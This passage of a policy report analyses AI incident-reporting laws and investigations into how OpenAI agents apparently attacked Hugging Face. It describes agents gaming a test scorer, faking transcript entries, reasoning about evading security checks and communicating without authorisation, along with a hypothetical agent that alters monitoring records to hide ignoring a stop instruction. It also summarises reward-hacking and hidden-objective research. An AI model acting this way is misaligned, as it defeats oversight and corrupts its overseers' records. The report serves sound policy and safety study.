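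### What Wiener and OpenAI want changed

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has become more critical since the break-in. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but didn't regard the work as finished. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, since SB 1047's definition included models acting on their own and failures of technical controls. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

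OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, also called for a stronger law. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, the company asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout model development. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

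The proposal addresses a real weakness, because a company can't report what it hasn't found, and Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed until it searched its logs. The word "could" would also include failed attempts, so the proposal covers more than a rule that applies only after harm occurs.

However, the passages that Engadget and Constantin quote don't ask for a change to the definition of a critical safety incident. Unless lawmakers also changed that definition, a developer could detect an attack like the one on Hugging Face, comply with the monitoring rule and still not have to tell the state. OpenAI's wording would also leave out some serious events. An agent that deleted a company's data without reading it might not have compromised confidential information, and an agent that took over part of OpenAI's own network would not have attacked a third party.

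Some people suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the proposal could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb the cost of regulation. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the monitoring duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 already does with its heaviest duties.

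The amendment OpenAI requested does not appear to have become law by late November 2026. OpenAI asked for it ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that the Assembly approved SB 813, the bill on independent assessments, on 30 August. That bill adds a new chapter to the Government Code and doesn't change SB 53's reporting definition. The Governor's experts have since recommended wider incident reporting, so legislators may return to the idea in 2027.

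### The case for a high threshold

Defenders of the current definition can point out that AI models often misbehave. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every attempt to get around a rule counted as a safety incident, developers could send Cal OES thousands of such reports, and an official might overlook a serious one.

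Companies already have this problem with their own monitoring systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that people have to check large numbers of automated alerts, and that this burden grows as the monitoring becomes more sensitive. A state office with few specialists would struggle more than a developer.

Physical harm is also fairly easy to recognise. A company can usually find out whether someone broke an arm, but it's much harder to decide whether an agent that ignored one instruction and then obeyed the next was briefly out of control. Removing the harm requirement without defining loss of control would therefore make the law broader but less clear.

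A low threshold could even discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to search its old logs and publish what it found. If it had been required to report each discovery, and had perhaps faced a subpoena as a result, its lawyers might have been less willing to support the search. This is one reason to combine wider reporting with a duty to monitor, so that a company can't avoid reports by not looking for problems.

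These are good arguments against an open-ended duty, but they don't justify the present one. The deception clause already requires difficult judgements about purpose, evaluations and catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the information in a report before anyone can make those judgements, so it makes little sense to require them first. They would instead base the duty on how much an event changes officials' understanding of risk. That would cover surprising incidents, but "surprising" is hardly easier to define than "deceptive".

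A short list of concrete events would be easier to apply. Lawmakers could require a report whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights, or whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The second rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and also Anthropic's breaches if it included models below the frontier threshold. It wouldn't have overwhelmed the state with reports, since Anthropic found only three such cases in about 141,000 logs.

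The rule would still not cover some near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox and goes no further. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response, and rulemaking powers so that officials can stop collecting information they no longer need. For example, California could ask developers to report sandbox escapes every three months, alongside the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send.

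Developers could also report incidents with a common cause together. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU already requires banks and other financial firms to do this with related computer failures, because a series of small failures can reveal a serious weakness. If many of the losses of control that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to California's investigators had the same few causes, officials could have seen the pattern from a handful of grouped reports instead of reading dozens of separate accounts.

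## The view that a developer's account cannot settle the cause

Even if lawmakers required developers to report every near miss, officials would still have to decide how much to trust a developer's explanation of the cause. Neither law requires an incident report to give a cause, but a developer may volunteer one, and an official with no other evidence will be tempted to accept it.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, supply much of the material for a more sceptical response. They list the kinds of cause that can lie behind an AI agent's failure and the records an investigator would need to tell them apart. They published this framework in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so applying it to the two laws takes some extra argument:

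1. The same failure can have several different causes, alone or in combination.
2. A short written account usually fits more than one of them.
3. The developer decides what goes into the account, may not know the cause when it writes, and has reasons to prefer some explanations.
4. A reader who has only the account can't check it.

On this view, a developer's own account can't settle what caused a failure, and in particular whether training did. This claim is easy to overstate, because "can't settle" could mean that the account is worthless or only that it leaves real doubt.

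### The possible causes

In the March 2027 example, a model used inside the company altered monitoring records to hide that it had ignored an instruction to stop. Suppose the model was running as an agent on a long programming job. Any of these causes could have led to the same behaviour:

| Possible cause | How it could lead the agent to alter its records | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
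| Rewards in training | The scoring program rewarded finished jobs and gave nothing for stopping on request | The reinforcement-learning environment, and checkpoints from before and after that stage |
| Training data | The data included many examples of people tidying up logs after a mistake | The data, and a version of the model retrained without those examples |
| A later fine-tune | A team adapted the model for unattended work and weakened its tendency to obey a stop instruction | The record of changes, and the version from before the fine-tune |
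| System prompt (the standing instructions for every job) | One line told the agent to keep its logs free of errors | The prompt, and new runs without that line |
| Tool permissions | The agent could edit its own monitoring records | The permission settings, and new runs without that access |
| A misconfigured test | Engineers meant to give the agent dummy records in an exercise but connected the real ones | The configuration files and the task description |
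| A malicious user | Someone hid an instruction to delete records in a file the agent read | The prompts and files the agent received |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. An agent that has learned to finish jobs by any means might cause no trouble until someone gives it access to its own records, and a different model might cause no harm with the same access.

Ezell and colleagues draw on investigations of human error in fields such as aviation, and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the causes into system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, and contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. System factors include training, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes material between a model and its tools). A finding that the system was at fault therefore does not necessarily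 mean that training was the cause.

Two incidents in 2025 show why the difference matters. In April, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update, and OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. To users, both must have looked like a chatbot suddenly behaving oddly, and the public explanation in each case came from the company.

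The framework also has a category for the agent's own errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. Such an explanation can sound more complete than it is. If the developer in the March example wrote that its agent had misunderstood the instruction to stop, it would have described the failure in more detail without explaining it, because either poor training or a badly worded instruction could have caused the misunderstanding.

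Short descriptions easily lose this sort of distinction. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the system misidentified a stop sign. A database without enough detail might record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though an engineer would need to fix different things.

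### What the developer knows and chooses to tell

Suppose the developer in the March example adds to its report, accurately, that a misconfigured environment gave the agent permission to edit its monitoring records and that engineers have corrected the setting.

The developer's account explains how the agent was able to alter the records but not why it did so. Permission alone doesn't explain the change, since people often leave alone files they are allowed to edit.

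The developer may know more than it reports. For example, the same model might have tried to edit its records a week earlier, in an environment with the correct permissions, and failed. That would be strong evidence against blaming the setting alone, but it isn't among the four items that a report must contain. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred developers from knowingly making misleading "omissions" in the documents they produced. The current text bans false or misleading statements but doesn't mention omissions. A half-truth can still mislead, so a developer would be taking a risk if it wrote "the setting was the only cause", but it would be much safer if it described the setting and said nothing more.

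Often the developer won't know the cause either. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI said only that its changes "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues add that developers may not use the best available methods of causal analysis. An engineer who finds a wrong setting also has to fix it immediately, and is then under less pressure to ask whether the model would have behaved properly with the right setting.

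A developer usually has a commercial motive to blame the setup rather than the model. It can correct a permission setting in an afternoon and tell customers that the problem affected one internal system. If the model's weights are at fault, it may have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

Legal motives are less predictable. In its complaint against OpenAI, California mostly criticises how the company set up its tests, so a developer facing a similar lawsuit might prefer to describe its model's behaviour as unforeseeable. Blaming a malicious user or a careless contractor is convenient in almost any case. Ezell and colleagues think developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally", which is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured how often those incentives distort an account.

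An official who has only the developer's sentence about the misconfigured environment can't tell whether that explanation is complete. Besides the permission settings and logs, the official would want the agent's reasoning trace (the text it wrote while working through the job), which might show why it edited the records. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions, so even a full set of logs might not show what role training played.

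### The example in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the developer's report should change an official's mind. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats training and setup as mutually exclusive causes.

In a hypothetical set of 200 incidents that look like the one in March, the setup caused 100 and training caused the other 100, so the official considers the two causes equally likely before reading the report. The developer blames a misconfigured environment in 90 of the 100 incidents caused by the setup and in 60 of the 100 caused by training. In those 60, either engineers found a faulty setting and looked no further, or the company preferred to blame the environment.

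| | Setup to blame | Training to blame |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 100 |
| The developer blames the environment | 90 | 60 |
| The developer blames the environment, and an earlier checkpoint then behaves well | 9 | 54 |

Developers blame the environment in 150 of these reports and are right in 90 of them, so the official's confidence that the environment was to blame should rise from 50% to 60%. The report is fairly weak evidence because the developer would probably have blamed the environment even if training had been the cause.

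Suppose someone runs an earlier checkpoint in the same faulty environment and it leaves the records alone. This result has a probability of 0.9 if training caused the failure, but 0.1 if the setup did, because a setup that makes almost any model fail should make this one fail too. That leaves 54 training cases and 9 setup cases, so the probability that training caused the failure rises to about 86%.

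The same calculation is shorter in odds. The report favours the setup by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and the checkpoint test favours training by a factor of 9. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of 6 to 1 in favour of training (9 divided by 1.5).

The test could also vindicate the developer. If the earlier checkpoint had altered the records too, the probability that the setup was to blame would be about 93%, far higher than the report alone could justify. An honest developer with a good explanation can therefore gain from letting others test it.

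A careless test would be much less informative. Earlier checkpoints are often less capable, and one might behave well only because it never found the monitoring records. If an earlier checkpoint had an even chance of behaving well when the setup was the cause, its good behavior would put the probability that training was the cause at only about 55%. An investigator should first confirm that the earlier checkpoint can edit the records when asked. The calculation also assumes that the developer hadn't already run the test and written its report to suit the result.

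Its biggest simplification is to treat the two causes as mutually exclusive. The earlier checkpoint might behave well in the faulty environment, and the later one might behave well once engineers correct the permissions. Changing either the training or the setup would then have prevented the failure, so training would be a cause even though the developer's sentence about the environment was true. An official who read "misconfigured environment" as "not the model's training" would be drawing a conclusion the developer hadn't stated.

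### New York's section 1427(3)

Under section 1427(3) of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may still argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was to blame for alleged harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

Lawyers and policy analysts describe the clause differently. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) credits Governor Hochul with the clause and presents it as a concession that lets companies limit their liability by "hedging" about what they controlled and what third parties controlled. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) treats it as a clarification and finds that neither state's law offers an affirmative defence or a safe harbour. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the accusations are true, and a safe harbour protects any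 company that meets certain conditions.

Gluck's reading fits the clause's wording better. The clause gives the developer a right to make a claim, but it doesn't create a presumption in the developer's favour or require the state to disprove the claim.

The clause's history also suggests that it didn't come from Hochul's negotiations. The legislature had already passed a very similar clause in June 2025, according to the text AGORA reproduces. An earlier version of the bill, S. 6953-A, which the New York State Senate published, had no such clause. It would have required yearly independent audits and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto customers in return for access to its products. By June, legislators had removed both provisions and added the right to blame others.

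The June text also had a test for disputes over harm inflicted by another person. It would have attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Gluck notes that the current law no longer contains the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language. Developers can still blame an outsider, but the act now gives courts less guidance for assessing that claim.

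The clause concerns responsibility for harm, not the technical cause of a failure. A developer that misconfigures its own test environment is still responsible, even though the cause lies in the setup. If a contractor secretly corrupts the training data, the developer could reasonably say that the contractor was responsible, although different training might have prevented the failure. A successful argument under section 1427(3) therefore wouldn't show that training was sound.

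The clause may not apply in the March example, because it refers to "alleged harm, injury or damage" and a model's deception can be reportable without causing any. The developer could still blame the environment, since nothing in the act forbids that, but it wouldn't need section 1427(3) to do so.

The clause also doesn't excuse a developer for filing late, because the state penalises a failure to report, whoever caused the incident. A developer might argue that the clause stops the state from penalising it for falsely blaming a customer, since the clause begins "Nothing in this article" and the ban on misleading statements is in the same article. A court would probably reject this argument, because a right to argue a point doesn't normally include a right to lie about the facts. The June version began "Nothing in this subdivision", which gave the argument less support.

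SB 53 has no equivalent clause. This probably makes little difference, because it doesn't prohibit developers from blaming others either, and both laws leave existing rights and remedies in place.

### When a developer admits fault

In the calculation, the developer's explanation was weak evidence because it was convenient for the developer. An inconvenient explanation deserves more weight. Suppose that, in the same 200 incidents, the developer blames training whenever it doesn't blame the environment, which happens in 40 of the cases where training is the cause and 10 of the others. If the developer blamed training in its report, the probability that training was the cause would rise from 50% to 80%, even if nobody had examined any artifacts.

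California courts apply similar reasoning to hearsay. They usually exclude it, but the rules of evidence make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The speaker must also have had enough knowledge of the subject. That requirement matters here because a company can sincerely blame its training three days after an incident and be wrong.

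It can also be hard to tell which explanation is inconvenient for the developer. A developer that blames "one faulty training environment, which we have since removed" names training as the cause but also reassures customers that the problem is over. A developer that expects a lawsuit over its poor security might rather blame training than admit that it ignored warnings about the setup. An official has to ask what the developer stood to lose from that particular statement when it filed the report.

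A developer's admission is most useful as evidence that an incident happened. A developer gains little by falsely reporting that its own model deceived it, so an official can usually believe that the deception occurred, even while doubting the developer's explanation for it.

### When outsiders can test the model

Outside researchers can do some checking of a developer's account if the public can use the model. A researcher could give the model a programming job, dummy monitoring records and an instruction to stop, then repeat this in many environments with different prompts and permissions. If the model kept altering the records, that would be good evidence that the failure wasn't limited to one bad setting. If an older public version was clearly capable of editing the records but behaved well in the same tests, that would be evidence that training caused the failure.

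This works best when a developer has published the weights, because researchers can then run the model on their own computers, where no one can change it without their knowledge. Some developers also publish versions from before and after fine-tuning, so anyone can compare the two.

Public information may not be enough to establish a failure's cause, even when outsiders find the failure themselves. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues examined the public accounts and identified several contributing factors, including that the filters had missed the hidden instructions and the model had followed them. But they couldn't determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's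 instructions from the user's or had distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. To investigate that, they wanted activity logs, reasoning traces and details of Microsoft's defences.

A failed attempt to reproduce an incident proves even less. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator may need the same model version and runtime environment. If the developer has updated the model since the incident, or the outsider's prompt differs from the original in a way that matters, good behaviour in the new test doesn't show that the original problem came from the setup. In the March example, the model was in internal use, so outsiders would have nothing to test if the company never released it.

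### Penalties and voluntary access

The threat of a penalty for false statements should make developers' accounts more reliable, but only by discouraging dishonesty. Suppose that 40 of the 60 training cases in which the developer wrongly blamed the environment were honest mistakes and 20 were deliberate. If penalties prevented all 20 deliberate ones, a report blaming the environment would raise the probability that the setup was the cause to about 69% instead of 60%. The improvement is useful but modest, because a company can't report a cause that its engineers haven't found.

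Voluntary access could do more, and developers already let outsiders examine their models in other circumstances. Ezell and colleagues cite the tests that British and American government institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and suggest similar arrangements for incident investigators. It would hardly matter that access was voluntary if independent experts could choose which checkpoints to compare, rerun the incident and publish their findings without the company's approval.

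Those conditions are hard to meet, and a developer that controls the invitation controls most of them. It could offer the final model but not the earlier checkpoints, or give access after it has routinely deleted old logs. Delay could be a real problem. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for some violations of its usage policies. A developer that had found something damaging would also have the strongest reason not to invite anyone.

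Until voluntary access is routine, officials can't infer much from a company's refusal to let investigators in. Even an honest company might refuse because it fears a leak of trade secrets or model weights. If companies with good explanations usually invited investigators in, officials could grow suspicious of those that didn't.

### How much of the argument survives

The replies refute the strongest version of the argument, that a developer's account is never good evidence of the cause. An admission against the developer's own interest can be quite persuasive, and so can the conclusions of a thorough investigation filed weeks later. Outsiders can also sometimes test a model themselves, through public access or at the developer's invitation.

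The view still holds in a narrower set of cases. If a developer might well have given the same explanation whatever the cause, and nobody else can test that explanation, it cannot show whether training caused the incident.

This claim will probably apply to most first reports that mention a cause, especially in New York, where developers have only 72 hours to report. It would apply to fewer reports if officials knew how reliable each developer's past explanations had been. The result of the calculation depended on how often the developer wrongly blamed the environment, and officials can't know that rate until someone has checked a fair number of the developer's reports against the evidence.

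A few reporting systems already allow for this uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a classification scheme that marks each technical cause of an incident as either "known" or "potential". It also reports that the European Commission asks for the likely cause on its form at first and for the definitive one in a final report. Cal OES or the DFS office could adopt the same practice without a new law, at least in its own files. For the March incident, an official who had seen only the developer's report would record the misconfigured environment as a potential cause and note that nobody had tested whether training was another.

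## What investigators found when they had access to evidence

OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August 2026. Both drew on far more evidence than the four items in an incident report, and that evidence changed the explanation of what the agents were doing and why. Only OpenAI investigated whether training was the cause, and the public has only the company's account of what it found.

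### Six days at OpenAI

The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It states that OpenAI gave them access and that the two sides agreed on seven questions and on the period from 26 June to 13 July. The team spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July and returned twice in August, for six days in all.

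OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions with the original reasoning traces. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access, even for its own researchers. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

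OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit worrying that a bad experience might stop companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

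*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The criticism is fair about the scope and the redactions but less fair about the data, because OpenAI supplied far more by the third visit than at the first.

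The team worked with about 285 transcripts on its first two visits. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. The team received nearly all of the rest on its third visit, and only then learned that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries. All the faked entries the team found were small tests, but a report written after the first visit would have missed them.

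OpenAI's own investigators had no set time limit and could choose what to examine. The company hired the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the METR and Redwood assessment would inform its own report. The METR and Redwood team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

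### What the agents were looking for

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI similarly wrote in August that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded from the evidence that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

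In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym research paper that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the right vulnerability. So they looked for ways to fool this check and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

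As far as the outside team could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. Nobody could have learned from the damage there that the check was off.

The two explanations differ less than they appear to. The outside team had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, with many showing both. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60 as motivated by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't have time to check the labels carefully. These numbers don't settle whether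 the two explanations disagree, and the evidence probably supports nothing more specific than "mainly the scorer".

Both reports agree that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. When agents planned to tamper with transcripts, their stated aim was to fool the scorer. However, the outside team found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. This is relevant to whether the agents had subverted their developer's controls.

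The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. This weakens the analysis because other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent sent Hugging Face malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model reviewing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

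### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The outside team couldn't say how training had produced the behaviour, because that question was outside its scope. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board.

OpenAI used AI tools to search the reasoning traces from past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely.

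In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this behavior too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one run that contributed to the research model.

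Agents had been using OpenAI's internal software store as a message board since May, and OpenAI trained the research model during that period. In one of the training runs that produced the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool.

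This is good evidence that training contributed, especially as it goes against the company's own interest. But a rising trend is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because a model becomes more capable during training and may find more loopholes even if no one rewards it for looking. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with those loopholes closed, or at least put earlier and later checkpoints through the same test. Its report describes neither, but OpenAI has kept the checkpoints in restricted storage, so the second comparison may still be possible.

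OpenAI also has strong evidence implicating the setup. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. This comparison is useful to an investigator because it changes the setup while presumably keeping the weights fixed. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had already restricted access to the one that led the attack.

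Both causes were probably real. Training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and the evaluation gave them impossible tasks, a lot of time and few restraints. In its one-sentence summary, OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. If a developer put that sentence in an incident report, it would be accurate, but the reader wouldn't learn that training had rewarded cheating.

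### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic's account of its incidents changed as it examined more evidence. In July, it said its models had not deliberately tried to escape their test environments. At the August hearing, it maintained that the models had thought they were still in an exercise.

According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by September Anthropic was less confident in its July diagnosis, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning traces. For its new diagnosis, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, questioned the models outside the original context and examined their internal activity. It now pointed to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from the model's words alone.

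Anthropic also found biased reasoning, most clearly in Claude Mythos 5, which did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours seen in the incidents. If other models do better on the same tests, the setup can't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic then searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning, a step that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out at OpenAI. It was cautious about its simulated reproductions of the incidents because the models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

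On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January during test sessions that its first review missed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that METR would investigate for eight weeks and could extend the investigation. METR would get transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with it. Those terms are broader than OpenAI's, though the newspaper did not mention access to checkpoints or training data.

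METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by late November. On 5 November it published a report on the pace of Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate work. That report shows how publication rights can limit even a well-informed investigator. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

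### Three explanations from 2025

Developers had named causes for failures before, usually without an outside investigator. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI attributed the problem to training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

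Users saw the flattery start with the update and fade after OpenAI restored the previous version, so something in the update probably caused it. But the update combined several changes, and only OpenAI had the separate reward signals and intermediate models needed to tell which ones were responsible.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the problem, and then restored the old model. Changing the instructions can therefore suppress a fault that came from training. If a failure disappears after someone edits the prompt, an investigator can't conclude that the prompt caused it. The same caution applies to OpenAI's hundredfold improvement on ExploitGym.

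xAI blamed the setup when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". The company said that a software update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model.

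xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could see it remove a line about politically incorrect claims during the incident. They couldn't inspect the code that xAI blamed, or the experiments it said it had used to find the offending instructions. Even if xAI was right about those instructions, its claim that the model was uninvolved went too far. A model with different training might have read the same instructions as permission to be blunt, without praising Hitler. To find out, someone would need to give the same instructions and posts to several models.

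Sometimes the cause lies outside both training and instructions. Users complained in August and September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had quietly changed the model. The company traced the decline to three infrastructure faults, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users couldn't have identified these faults from the answers alone.

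### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

After a real incident, nobody can check an investigation's findings against a known correct answer. Researchers can create a case that has one by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

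Four teams that knew nothing about the flaw had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded. They used several methods, including searches of the data and tools that break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the flaw.

The result favours access, but it is one small experiment. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team lacked both weights and data, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The researchers had also taught the model its flaw through documents that openly described it, which made searching the data more productive than it would be for a flaw learned by accident, when nobody would have written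 such documents.

*AuditBench*, a 2026 successor, suggests that access to weights is less useful than the 2025 results implied. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that examined a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts and collected the answers. Hidden behaviour was easier to detect in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it. Questioning a model can therefore work, despite the fourth team's failure in 2025, and weights are of limited use to an investigator without good methods for interpreting them.

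Both experiments test whether an investigator can find a hidden tendency. But after an incident, officials usually know what the model did and want to know what caused it.

### Tracing misconduct to training

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study by Anthropic and Redwood Research. "Reward hacking" is the usual term for the kind of cheating seen in the boat race. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to those methods.

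The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. Because the tasks and rewards stayed the same, the difference came from how the model learned to treat its own cheating. A comparison like this can support attributing misconduct to training in a way that OpenAI's trend lines can't.

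The study makes OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack more plausible because it shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to worse behaviour. It doesn't prove that this happened at OpenAI, which used different models and tasks. Ordinary safety training made the model in the study behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. An official testing such a model after an incident could therefore wrongly clear it if they only chatted with it.

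### When the training data looks harmless

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal learning* that reading a model's training data can completely fail to reveal the source of an unwanted behaviour. They made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although its new training data never mentioned an animal.

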